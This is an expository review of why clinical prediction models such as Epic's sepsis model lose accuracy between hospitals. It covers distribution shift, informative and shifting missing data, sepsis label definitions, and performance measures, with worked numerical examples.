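# Distribution shift and missing data as obstacles to using clinical prediction models across hospitals

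## Hospital records, prediction models and the measures used to judge them

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses a patient's hospital records to estimate the probability of an event such as death, a dangerous infection or readmission within a month. Hospitals use these models mostly to decide which patients need attention soonest. Developers build each model from the records of past patients at one or a few hospitals, and other hospitals then adopt it. Its accuracy can drop when they do, partly because patients differ between hospitals and partly because hospitals can record different information about the same patient.

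Imagine a woman of 70 who comes to an emergency department with a fever, a fast pulse and some confusion. Her doctors would worry about sepsis, in which an infection leads to organ failure. At Hospital A, a nurse follows a standing order and, within the first hour, draws blood to measure lactate, a substance that tends to build up when tissues run short of oxygen. At Hospital B, a doctor examines her, suspects a urinary infection, starts antibiotics and never orders the test. Hospital B has broken no firm rule. In SCCM's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), the Society of Critical Care Medicine recommends the test only weakly, on evidence that it rates as low in certainty. The woman's body is in the same state in both places, but the model receives different inputs:

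| Input | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 70 | 70 |
| Temperature | 38.9 °C | 38.9 °C |
| Heart rate | 112 | 112 |
| Lactate | 3.4 mmol/L | (blank) |
| Lactate recorded? | yes | no |

How the missing result affects her score depends on how the model's developers handled missing results. If the program fills in a normal value, she looks healthier than she is. If the model was trained on data from a hospital where doctors skipped the test only in patients who looked well, the missing result itself may lower her score. If hardly anyone at the training hospital got the test, the missing result barely changes her score.

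### How a hospital record comes about

An electronic health record is a by-product of care and billing. A clerk registers the visit, and a triage nurse enters the complaint and the first temperature, pulse and blood pressure. Doctors order tests and drugs, and the system records the time of each order. The laboratory returns results, nurses log the doses they give, and doctors write free-text notes. After the patient leaves, coders translate the stay into billing codes for the insurer. None of these people are collecting data for a prediction model. In the United States, one health system's record of a patient is also often incomplete because, as *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* (2025) points out, patients use several health systems whose records are separate.

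Hospital staff make each entry in a record for a reason, and that reason can be as informative as the entry. Staff usually draw routine blood in the early morning so that results are ready for the ward round three or four hours later. A sample sent at another hour often means that someone was worried, according to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* (2024). In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied 272 common laboratory tests in all 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals over one year in 2005 and 2006. For 233 of the tests, the presence of an order, regardless of the result, was associated with whether the patient survived the next three years. In a second comparison, the timing of orders predicted survival better than the results did for 118 of 174 tests.

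Sicker patients have more data in their records. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia and whose health had been classified by anaesthetists. Patients in class 4, who had severe disease, had about five times as many days with laboratory results as those in the healthiest class. A researcher who keeps only patients with "enough" data therefore tends to select the sicker ones.

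Billing codes are also biased, because they depend on severity and cost. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* (2025) gives the example of two intravenous fluids used to treat sepsis. Patients who get expensive albumin are more likely to have a sepsis code, whereas those who get cheap salt solutions have one only if they are gravely ill.

### From the record to a risk score and an alert

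Before training a model, developers must convert these irregular records into a table with one row per patient per time period and one column per variable. *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models* (2024) used 12-hour blocks, which produced 870,869 rows from 105,198 patients. If nobody ran a test during a block, its cell is empty. Many gaps in the data appear only at this step, rather than because a result was lost or never recorded.

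The developers then mark which past patients went on to have the outcome, and fit the model. In logistic regression, the classic method, the fitted model is a single formula:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

The x's are the inputs (age, heart rate, lactate) and the b's are weights. Fitting the model means choosing the weights that bring the computed risks as close as possible to past patients' outcomes. Many newer models instead use gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. A tree can send patients with no recorded lactate down a separate branch, so the developers do not have to fill in the missing value.

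*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a working prediction model, the second version of the Early Detection of Sepsis model from Epic, a company that sells hospital record systems. Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern United States, trained it on about 250,000 of its own patient visits. The inputs include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments, drugs given and procedures. Every 15 minutes the program computes a score from 0 to 100 for every adult in the hospital. If the oxygen entry is blank, the program treats the patient as breathing room air. It leaves all other blanks as they are.

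Each hospital must choose the threshold score that triggers an alert. In the Boston study, which hid the scores from clinicians, a threshold of 9 would have flagged 21% of all visits and caught 82% of the sepsis cases. A higher threshold interrupts clinicians less often but misses more patients with sepsis.

### Why values are missing

Statisticians classify missing values by why they are missing, using Donald Rubin's scheme. A value is missing completely at random if its absence has nothing to do with the patient. *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* (2025) gives the example of a laboratory technician who forgets to record a result.

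The misleading term "missing at random" means that the chance of a value being missing depends only on information the record does contain. For example, nurses might measure lactate mostly in patients with a recorded temperature above 38.5 °C, with the choice of whom to test otherwise random. Among patients with the same temperature, those with and without a lactate result are then alike, so a statistician can use the measured values to estimate the missing ones. Filling in missing values with estimates is called imputation.

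A value is missing not at random if the gap depends on the missing value itself, or on something related to it that nobody recorded. For example, a doctor sees that a patient is pink, warm and chatting, and orders no lactate. The lactate would probably have been normal, but the record contains neither the result nor the doctor's impression. This is probably the most common kind of missing data in hospitals. *Developing Clinical Prediction Models Using Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data* (2022) makes this argument for blood pressure, because clinicians generally measure it for a medical reason and the record seldom captures everything that went into the decision. Research on imputation has tended to assume gaps that are easier to handle. *Prediction Pipeline Selection for Incomplete Clinical Data* (2026) cites a review of 46 studies, 63% of which simulated completely random gaps.

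Those three categories describe why a value is missing. Missingness is informative when knowing whether a value was recorded helps to predict the patient's outcome. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* (Groenwold, 2020) gives the example of cholesterol. A family doctor who thinks a patient has a low risk of heart problems sees no need to measure cholesterol, so patients without a measurement probably do better than patients with one, whatever the result. Hospital data show the same pattern. In *Prediction of postoperative infections by strategic data imputation and explainable machine learning* (2025), surgical patients who developed an infection had six times the odds of getting a test for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, on the seventh day after the operation.

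Developers can use this signal by adding a missing indicator, an extra input that shows whether a value was recorded (the last row of the table above). The indicator helps as long as doctors keep ordering tests for the same reasons, but Groenwold warns that they may stop doing so once they learn how the model uses their orders.

### Sepsis and its constructed label

Dutta and colleagues call Epic's sepsis model perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care. Sepsis is a good test of prediction models because predicting it depends so much on records. The guideline *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (2026) defines sepsis as life-threatening acute organ dysfunction due to infection, and reports about 49 million cases and 13 million sepsis-related deaths a year. An early warning could save lives because early treatment matters.

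No test is definitive for sepsis, which SCCM describes as a clinical diagnosis that no single marker should rule in or out. The agreed criteria have also changed. In 1991 a consensus conference required a presumed infection and two of four signs, such as fever and a fast pulse. *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders* (2025) notes that these criteria often included people whose illness was not an infection. The 2016 definition, Sepsis-3, moved the emphasis to failing organs.

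A sepsis prediction model needs a yes or no for every past patient, but the record contains no such entry, so researchers have to construct one from other data. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* (Cohen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for intensive care patients. Researchers first infer that a doctor suspected infection from a blood culture (a search for bacteria in the blood) and a course of antibiotics, with the culture no more than 24 hours after the antibiotic or the antibiotic no more than 72 hours after the culture. They then look, around that time, for a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score, which grades the failure of organs such as the lungs and kidneys. Finally, they must date the onset of sepsis to the suspected infection, the organ failure, or whichever came earlier. The Sepsis-3 definition doesn't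 specify which to use, and published studies have used all three. In one intensive care database, the number of admissions with sepsis ranged from 867 to 2,178, depending on this choice and the exclusions that followed from it.

Sepsis also has several definitions, which produce different rates. Dutta and colleagues applied three of them to the same 198,494 visits. They found sepsis in 2.9% of visits using Sepsis-3, 2.0% using the surveillance rule of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and 1.2% using a rule based on the one Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, uses to judge hospital quality. The criteria are still changing, and *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (2025) introduced new scoring thresholds for organ failure.

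The number of sepsis cases a hospital records depends partly on how readily its doctors order cultures and antibiotics. A hospital that orders them more readily can record more sepsis than another with identical patients, and a model trained on its records reflects those ordering habits as well as the disease.

### Sensitivity, positive predictive value, AUROC and calibration

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the alert catches. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the alert leaves alone. Neither tells a nurse what she most wants to know when an alert appears, which is how likely it is to be right. That is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, and it depends heavily on how common the condition is:

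positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Two hospitals each use a hypothetical alert with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% on 10,000 patients. The condition affects 7% of the patients at the first hospital and 2% at the second.

| | 7% have the condition | 2% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 700 | 200 |
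| Correct alerts (60% of these) | 420 | 120 |
| Patients without the condition | 9,300 | 9,800 |
| False alerts (10% of these) | 930 | 980 |
| Positive predictive value | 420 / 1,350 = 31% | 120 / 1,100 = 11% |

The alert is no worse at distinguishing sick patients from well ones at the second hospital, but about eight in nine alerts there are false, compared with about two in three at the first. Staff at the second hospital may well stop responding to them.

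Both rates are realistic. Dutta and colleagues, using the CDC's rule, found sepsis in 2.0% of all visits and 7.0% of patients admitted through the emergency department. The unit of counting matters just as much. *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data* split its data into 12-hour blocks. The outcome occurred in 4.7% of patients but only 0.6% of blocks, so a study that counts blocks will tend to report a much lower positive predictive value than one that counts patients.

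AUROC, the measure that papers report most often, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a model gives a random patient with the outcome a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUROC of 1. For example, *Preserving Informative Presence* (2025) compared two versions of an early warning score. The version that used five vital signs and age reached 0.831. Adding whether anyone had ordered laboratory tests, but not the results, raised this to 0.849.

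Prevalence alone does not change AUROC, but the mix of patients does. By the CDC's rule, the Boston model had an AUROC of 0.85 across all visits and 0.69 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Most visits ended with the patient going home, and it is easy to rank a sprained ankle below a failing kidney. Take the easy comparisons away and the figure falls. (The worked example above is tidier than life for the same reason: it holds sensitivity and specificity fixed while the patients change.)

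A model's measured performance also depends on when the scores are counted. For Sepsis-3, the Boston model's AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues used only scores from before the first lactate order. The drop could mean that some of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis came from doctors already suspecting it. But the evidence is mixed. Cutting off the scores at the first blood culture or antibiotic order made no such difference, and in the lactate comparison the average positive predictive value across thresholds rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which may mean that the mix of patients had also changed.

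Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should have the condition. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Halving every risk produced by a well-calibrated model would leave its AUROC unchanged but make every prediction half what it should be. Users can also mistake a score for a risk, since a score of 60 on the Boston model's scale does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis.

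### Safety-net, private and academic hospitals

A safety-net hospital treats patients regardless of their insurance or ability to pay, so it serves many poor and uninsured people. A private hospital is any hospital, for-profit or nonprofit, that the government does not own. An academic hospital is affiliated with a medical school and often receives complex cases from other hospitals. A hospital can fit two or all three of these labels, because they describe its patients, its owner and its teaching.

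Most American safety-net hospitals are private. In *Characteristics of Safety-Net Hospitals, 2014*, Sutton, Washington and colleagues (2016) ranked the hospitals in each of 40 states by the share of stays that were uninsured or paid for by Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, and counted the top quarter in each state as safety-net hospitals. Of these 1,040 hospitals, 61% were private nonprofits, 20% were for-profit and 20% were public. About 32% were teaching hospitals, compared with 16% of the other hospitals.

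Which hospitals count as safety-net hospitals depends on the definition. *Funding for Safety Net Hospitals Uses Widely Varying Definitions*, from Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, summarises work by Paula Chatterjee and colleagues. They applied nine definitions to more than 4,500 hospitals, and each definition identified between 992 and more than 1,300 as safety-net hospitals. Definitions based on the share of a hospital's care that goes to poor patients tend to select small, rural, public hospitals, while those based on the total amount of such care select large urban ones. A result from one safety-net hospital may therefore be of little use in predicting what would happen at another.

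### External validation and distribution shift

External validation means testing a model on data from a hospital that took no part in training it. The new setting can be similar to the original or very different. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical heart disease risk model trained on hospital patients in Manchester. Researchers could test it in hospitals across the United Kingdom, or on people who visit a family doctor, which would be a much larger change of setting. Local validation is a hospital's test of a model on its own patients. The Boston study was a local validation but not an external one, because the training data came from the same hospitals in an earlier period.

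A model is trained on data from a source hospital and tested or used at a target hospital. When it performs worse at the target hospital, the usual explanation is distribution shift, which is a difference between the training data and the data the model is used on. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard types of shift in terms of the inputs X and the outcome Y.

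In covariate shift, the mix of inputs P(X) changes but the risk for a given set of inputs, P(Y|X), stays the same. This happens when a model trained on younger patients is used at a hospital with older ones, provided that a 75-year-old with given readings has the same risk at both. In label shift, the frequency of the outcome P(Y) changes, but the mix of inputs among patients with the outcome, and among those without it, stays the same. Sepsis might be three times as common at the target hospital but cause the same range of temperatures and pulse rates. In concept shift, P(Y|X) itself changes. If a hospital starts treating suspected infections within the hour, fewer patients with a given temperature and pulse will go on to organ failure, and a model trained on data from before the change will overstate their risk.

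Usage of these terms varies. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (2022) proposes using "covariate shift" even when the risk associated with given inputs also changes, which blurs the distinction from concept shift. Butler and colleagues consider mixtures of shift types more common in healthcare than pure ones. They add that the same statistical pattern can have several causes, each with its own remedy.

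Hospitals A and B also show what researchers call missingness shift, a difference between training and use in the rate of missing values or the reason for them. It can occur even when the two hospitals' patients are identical.

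## Theory of why accuracy falls when hospitals or missing data differ

Prediction models have failed at new hospitals since the first ones were built. In 1961 Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, for congenital heart defects, and it later failed on data from elsewhere. Bruce and Yarnall saw the same problem in 1966 with data from three sites, and attributed it to differences in how often each symptom accompanied each disease. By 1981 Tim de Dombal doubted that anyone could build a diagnostic program at one hospital that would work at others, because surveys had found that how common diseases were and how they presented varied greatly from place to place.

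In *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) argue that developers should expect models to fail at new sites. A hospital affects a model's accuracy only through its data, so if accuracy falls at a target hospital, some combinations of inputs and outcomes must be more or less common there than in the training data. This can happen for many reasons. The same hospital a few years later also counts as a new site. Adding a second hospital's data to the training set tends to restore accuracy there, but the model can still do little better than chance at a third.

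Some of the reasons are mistakes that developers can avoid. The rest come from the way hospitals care for patients and keep records.

### Mistakes in development

An overfitted model relies partly on patterns that arose by chance in its training data. It does worse on any new patients, including those at its own hospital, so a careful test there should expose the problem. Lasko and colleagues think that a noticeable share of reported failures at new hospitals are due to unrecognised overfitting.

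Information leaks are harder to spot. A leak occurs when the training data contain something that the model will not have when clinicians use it. Suppose developers train a sepsis model on records that run from admission until sepsis begins for patients who develop it, and from admission until discharge for everyone else. Only the second group's records include the days just before discharge, when staff take patients off ventilators. The model can then learn to treat coming off a ventilator as a sign that a patient will not develop sepsis. It will do well in testing, because the test data have the same flaw, but worse on a ward, where it has to make predictions before patients' stays are over.

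Fixing leakage between training and test data doesn't guarantee that a model will work at other hospitals. The data for CheXNet, a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, were at first split by image instead of by patient, so images of one person could appear in both the training set and the test set. After this was corrected, the model still failed at other sites.

A target hospital may also define its variables differently. Two hospitals can use the same international coding system for laboratory tests but assign different codes to equivalent tests, so a model that uses one hospital's code receives no result for that test at the other. The definition of the outcome can also differ. Lasko and colleagues attribute part of the drop in accuracy in one well-known test of Epic's sepsis model to the testers' more careful definition of sepsis.

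The last mistake is to use a model to answer a question it was not trained on. In 1997 researchers built a model of death from pneumonia using patients who had received ordinary hospital care. They wanted to know which patients could safely stay at home, and they stated their assumption that low-risk patients would do about as well there as in hospital. This was false for people with asthma, who survived more often than other pneumonia patients because doctors tended to send them straight to intensive care. At home they would have been in more danger than most. Researchers in a 2015 study noticed the odd result and proposed changing the model's weight for asthma by hand. Lasko and colleagues object that the weight was correct for patients treated in hospital, and that the mistake was applying it to patients sent home.

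All four mistakes can be present from the start but go unnoticed until a second hospital tests the model. A drop in accuracy between hospitals is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that their patients or practices differ.

### How local practice gets into a prediction

Even careful model development would not remove the differences between hospitals that come from care itself. Lasko and colleagues show these differences in a causal diagram, using a heart attack as the example. Each arrow in the diagram points from one factor to another that it influences.

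| Symbol | Meaning | In a heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| T | The site, in place and time | One hospital in one year |
| C | Causes of the disease | Narrowed arteries, a blood clot |
| Z | The disease itself | Sudden death of heart muscle |
| E | Effects of the disease | Chest pain, heart enzymes in the blood |
| S | Decisions about what to record and when | Ordering an enzyme test |
| O | What the record contains | The test result, a billing code |
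| Y | What the model predicts | Heart attack, yes or no |

Arrows run from the causes (C) to the disease (Z) to its effects (E). The site influences C because diet, exercise, genes and medication differ between populations, which makes the disease and its effects more or less common too. If hospitals differed only in this way, the differences would be fairly easy to handle.

Staff observe the death of heart muscle only indirectly, however, through tests, images and notes. The site affects which things they measure, when they measure them and how. For example, one hospital may test everyone with chest pain, while another tests only those who look ill. Methods differ because machines, chemical reagents, normal ranges and billing incentives all vary between sites. The decisions S can also depend on the patient's condition and on earlier results, as when one abnormal test leads a doctor to order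 the next.

A model estimates P(Y | O), the probability of the outcome given what the record contains. If it could see the true causes and effects, knowing the hospital would add nothing:

P(Y | C, E, T) = P(Y | C, E)

The record captures C and E only partially, and the hospital's practices affect what it contains. For example, if a hospital tests everyone on arrival, the fact that an enzyme test was ordered at three in the morning reveals little about the patient. If a night-time test requires a phone call to a senior doctor, the same order probably means that someone was worried. The entry is identical in both records, but the associated risk differs, which is concept shift.

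A powerful model will learn patterns that come from a hospital's routines if they help its predictions, because its training doesn't distinguish them from the biology of a disease. It can learn to identify which hospital a record came from, or what the use of a particular X-ray machine implies about a patient. Lasko and colleagues report that this happens even when the model's only input is the image's pixels.

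The equation above holds only if the site affects the outcome solely through C and E. That is plausible when the model predicts whether a patient has a disease now. For a model that predicts death within a month, the causes would have to include treatment, because treatment affects the risk of death and differs between hospitals.

### Which shifts can be corrected

A hospital with a failing model needs to know which kind of shift it has, but Butler and colleagues argue that the hospital often can't determine this from statistics alone. They imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital, where the inputs have a different distribution. Investigators try the standard remedy for covariate shift, which gives more weight to training patients who resemble those at the target hospital. This barely helps, because the two hospitals use different monitors that produce different readings for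 the same patient. The investigators needed to convert one monitor's readings to the other's scale.

Butler and colleagues group shifts by whether they arise from the patients, from how staff select, treat and measure patients, or from what the entries in a record mean. Patients may differ, for example, when a model built on hospital admissions moves to family doctors, whose patients are at an earlier stage of illness. The meaning of entries changed when COVID-19 got its own diagnosis code in April 2020, because earlier cases appear in records as pneumonia or respiratory failure. For each problem, the researchers propose drawing a causal graph with an extra square node for the hospital or period, and an arrow from that node to everything it changes.

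Where the arrow lands determines what developers can do. If it lands only on the frequency of the disease, the result is label shift, and the old model needs just a small correction. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and each patient's odds change by the same factor:

odds at target = odds at source × (overall odds at target / overall odds at source)

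Suppose a model trained at a hospital where 7% of patients have sepsis estimates a patient's risk at 30%. At a hospital where 2% have it, the same findings imply a risk of about 10%. The second hospital needs only its own sepsis rate to correct the estimate.

This doesn't work if the arrow points to the symptom. Butler and colleagues give the example of weight loss in lung cancer. If a health service widens its screening programme, it finds more cancers early, in people who have not yet lost much weight. This changes the relationship between weight loss and the diagnosis, so a model can't keep using weight loss as before. Developers would have to drop weight loss from the model or learn the new relationship from new data that include diagnoses.

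Some corrections require data that hospitals rarely have. Imagine a specialised hospital that admits people only if they are very ill, whether from heart failure, severe asthma or both. Among its patients, those without asthma tend to have worse heart failure, because otherwise they would not have been admitted. A model trained there will predict lower risk for patients with asthma, even if the two diseases are unrelated in the wider population. Developers can correct for this by giving each patient a weight of 1 / P(admitted | asthma, heart failure), which counts people with a low chance of admission more heavily. To estimate that chance, they need data on people the hospital turned away.

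The hardest case is when a hidden cause affects both the inputs and the outcome. Poverty, for example, might affect both without appearing in the record. If poverty is more common at the target hospital, the mix of inputs, the frequency of the outcome and the relationship between inputs and outcome can all change. *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (2024) confirms that neither the covariate-shift nor the label-shift assumption holds in this case. Its method can still adapt a model, but only if the record contains proxies for the hidden cause, such as a postcode that might indicate poverty.

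Butler and colleagues acknowledge that causal graphs of real systems are often wrong or incomplete, and that some influences, such as professional norms and how a hospital allocates its staff, may be impossible to represent in one.

### Missingness shift without indicators

Missing data can be analyzed more exactly, because the patients can be held constant while only the record-keeping changes. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) starts from a real case. Of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19, 40.5% were marked as vaccinated in a regional health provider's records. By official figures, between 75.7% and 90.3% of adults in the region had received at least one dose, many of them presumably at pharmacies or stadiums that did not report the doses to the provider. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate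 would suddenly rise without any change in the patients.

In their formal version, the source and target hospitals have the same distribution P(X, Y) of true inputs and outcomes. Neither hospital sees X in full. Each records

X̃ = X ⊙ ξ

where ξ is a list of ones and zeros, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. A one keeps the value and a zero erases it, so a missing value looks like a 0. Each input j goes missing purely at random at a fixed rate m_j, which differs between the hospitals. Nothing in the record distinguishes a missing value from a true zero, just as a blank vaccination field could mean either "no" or "nobody asked". The developer has inputs and outcomes from the source hospital but only inputs from the target.

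Zhou and colleagues prove that this setting isn't covariate shift, because a recorded 0 means something different at each hospital and so carries a different risk. They also prove that the best linear model for the source hospital can do worse at the target than predicting the average outcome for every patient, by an unlimited amount. Finally, they show that the available data are enough to determine the best model for the target, though not the missingness rates, and that a short formula gives the best linear model.

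The second result is surprising, since random gaps sound harmless. Putting numbers into one of their examples shows how it happens. Let x₁ have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and let

x₂ = −3x₁ + noise

y = 3x₁ + x₂ + noise

where each noise term is independent and also has a variance of 1. The source hospital records both inputs, and its best model is 3x₁ + x₂. The target hospital never records x₁, so the model receives a 0 in its place. For a patient with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −3, the model predicts 0 at the source hospital and −3 at the target.

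| Prediction used at the target hospital | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Source model, with x₁ read as 0 | 10 |
| The average outcome for everyone | 2 |
| Best linear model for the target's records, 0.1x₂ | 1.9 |

At the source hospital, the two inputs' effects on the prediction nearly cancel. If one input is removed, the model still makes the full adjustment for the other, which causes an error. Larger weights that cancel in the same way can make this error arbitrarily large.

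The third result depends on a ratio. If 25% of patients have a vaccination tag, perhaps half were vaccinated and half of the tags are missing, or perhaps a quarter were vaccinated and none are. The data can't settle which. But the two hospitals have the same true vaccination rate, so if 25% have a tag at one and 50% at the other, the second must record vaccinations twice as completely. Anyone can compute this ratio, (1 − m_target) / (1 − m_source), by counting. The formula for the best linear weights is then

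β_target = E[X̃_targetᵀ X̃_target]⁻¹ ( ratio ⊙ E[X̃_sourceᵀ Y] )

To apply the formula, the developer measures how each input is associated with the outcome at the source hospital, scales this by how completely the target records that input, and adjusts for the correlations among the target's inputs. (The paper's formula has r, its symbol for one minus the ratio, where its derivation has the ratio itself.) In the example above, the ratio is 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so the formula drops x₁ and gives x₂ the correct weight of 0.1.

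The adjustment worked well on simulated data that met the assumptions. In one simulation, two inputs carried the same information, but the source hospital mostly recorded one and the target hospital mostly recorded the other. The unadjusted linear model's error was 1.26 times that of always predicting the average, and the adjusted model's was 0.19 times. Gradient-boosted trees needed no adjustment in that simulation because they could use whichever input was present. The second result therefore applies to linear models, and more flexible models can sometimes avoid the problem.

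Zhou and colleagues also tested the adjustment on real records of intensive care patients from two American hospitals, and it made predictions of death within 48 hours worse. AUROC fell from 0.593 to 0.540 when the model moved from one hospital to the other and from 0.576 to 0.556 in the reverse direction, and mean squared error roughly tripled in both. The researchers suspect that the hospitals had different kinds of patients and that doctors chose whom to test. Either would violate the adjustment's assumptions, and a correction derived for one kind of shift can do harm when hospitals differ in another way.

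### When missing indicators are enough

Most hospital data are easier to handle than this, because a laboratory result that nobody ordered appears as a blank rather than a zero. The developer can then add indicators that mark which values are missing. Zhou and colleagues prove that with these indicators, missingness shift becomes covariate shift if the gaps either have nothing to do with the patient or depend only on inputs that are never missing, such as age.

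The proof comes down to a cancellation. Write x_c for the inputs that are always recorded. The risk for a patient with a given record is

P(Y | record) = [P(ξ | x_c) × Σ P(Y, x)] / [P(ξ | x_c) × Σ P(x)]

where the sums run over all the values that the missing inputs might have had. The hospital's testing policy enters only through P(ξ | x_c), which appears above and below the line and disappears. What remains is the same at both hospitals. A sufficiently flexible model trained at the source will therefore give correct risks at the target, as long as its training data included every pattern of gaps that the target produces. *Prediction with Incomplete Data under Agnostic Mask Distribution Shift* builds on the same idea, that each pattern of gaps has one best predictor that stays the same everywhere. Learning each predictor separately is hopeless, since 20 inputs can be present or absent in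 more than a million combinations, so the method learns them jointly.

Doctors often order tests for reasons that are missing from the record. In a hypothetical example, two hospitals have identical populations of 10,000 patients each. At Hospital A, doctors test the 20% of patients who look ill. Of the tested patients, 20% die, compared with 2% of the rest. Hospital B has a smaller laboratory and tests only a random quarter of the patients whom A would test. The example assumes that testing doesn't affect survival.

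| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | 2,000 | 500 |
| Deaths among the tested | 400 (20%) | 100 (20%) |
| Untested | 8,000 | 9,500 |
| Deaths among the untested | 160 (2%) | 460 (4.8%) |
| All deaths | 560 | 560 |

B's untested group contains 1,500 patients whom A would have tested, and 300 of them die. A model trained at A assigns untested patients a 2% risk. Their true risk at B is about 4.8%, so the model understates the risk of 95% of B's patients by more than half. It predicts 290 deaths in total, but 560 occur. A model trained at B would overstate risk at A.

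The example satisfies the basic definition of missingness shift, since the patients are the same and only the testing differs. But it violates the condition on the missing values, because testing depends on how ill a patient looks, which is not in the record. In the formula, the chance of a test varies among patients with identical records, so it stays inside the sums and does not cancel. If triage nurses at both hospitals recorded a score that captured everything A's doctors noticed, tested and untested patients with the same score would have the same risk, and the model would be correct at B.

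Ranking gets worse at B along with calibration. If the model's only input is whether someone ordered the test, its AUROC is 0.77 at A and 0.57 at B. Retraining at B would fix the calibration by replacing 2% with 4.8%, but it would not raise the AUROC, because B's records contain less information about who is ill.

Later theory has relaxed the conditions but not removed the obstacle. Rockenschaub, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Robust prediction under missingness shifts*, conclude that a model which uses informative missingness stays valid if the gaps at both hospitals depend only on recorded information, though in practice not every method is reliable even then. Stokes, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Adaptation under MNAR Missingness*, report that earlier methods for adapting models all assumed gaps of this kind, and they address the harder case in which the gaps depend on the missing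 values themselves. According to *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025), decision trees can be designed to need fewer values by using a value only where it is likely to be present, but they may also deteriorate if the target hospital collects data by different rules.

### Whether a model should use traces of local practice

A predictor is stable if it has the same relationship to the outcome at every hospital, and unstable otherwise. Whether someone ordered a test is a typical unstable predictor, but it is often very informative. In the Boston records that Agniel, Kohane and Weber studied, the timing of most tests predicted survival better than the results did. Researchers disagree about whether models should use such predictors.

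Butler and colleagues argue for leaving out inputs whose link to the outcome varies between clinics. Their example is a model that predicts severe dementia within two years from a blood marker and whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. Some clinics prescribe the drug only when symptoms are advanced, so a model trained there associates a prescription with imminent severe dementia. At a clinic that prescribes at the first signs, the model would give false alarms for patients who may have years before severe symptoms. Butler and colleagues mainly recommend dropping the prescription and relying on the marker, which they expect to be stable. But keeping the prescription might be reasonable if the loss of accuracy at the new clinic turned out to be small, and with data from that clinic, developers could reweight the training patients to match its prescribing.

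Lasko and colleagues think that removing unstable predictors could be disastrous in hospital records, because local practice affects nearly everything in them. Little would remain after removing every entry that depends on who measured what and when. They also point out that good doctors use the same information. For example, a radiologist reading a film wants to know who ordered it and why, and this is accepted practice.

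The two sides are partly talking about different inputs. One prescription is easy to give up when a good biological marker is available, and a sepsis model that gave up all laboratory orders would lose much more. Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, put the choice more precisely by distinguishing two probabilities that a model might estimate:

- P(Y | recorded values), which ignores the pattern of gaps
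- P(Y | recorded values, pattern of gaps), which uses it

Catoire and colleagues give the example of a patient with a head injury who may be taking blood thinners. Someone with a serious brain injury often can't say what drugs they take, so a blank in the medication field suggests a serious injury. The second probability takes account of the blank and the first doesn't, so the second is more accurate at the source hospital when the gaps are informative. They warn that a missingness shift can distort the second probability enough to cancel this gain, whereas a correct estimate of the first would be unaffected.

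In the two-hospital example, a model that ignores testing gives every patient the overall risk of 5.6%. Its predictions add up to the right number of deaths at both hospitals, but it can't tell one patient from another. A's model wrongly gives untested patients at B a risk of 2%, but its predictions there are still closer to patients' true risks on average, measured by squared error, unless B tests fewer than a fifth of the patients whom A would test. A different measure could change which model is better at B. For example, a hospital that reserved beds according to predicted deaths would do much better with the model that ignores testing, because A's model would leave it short of almost half the beds it needed.

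Ignoring the pattern of missing values is also difficult. To estimate the risk of death at a given lactate level, whether or not anyone measured it, a developer would need to know how untested patients with that level fared, but the record doesn't show which untested patients had it. Catoire and colleagues show that this risk can be estimated only with assumptions about why values are missing, while the risk given the recorded values and the pattern of missing ones can be estimated whatever the reason. A developer who leaves out indicators for missing values may still end up estimating the second risk, because if a program fills every blank with the same number, a flexible model can learn to use that number as a sign that nobody ordered the test.

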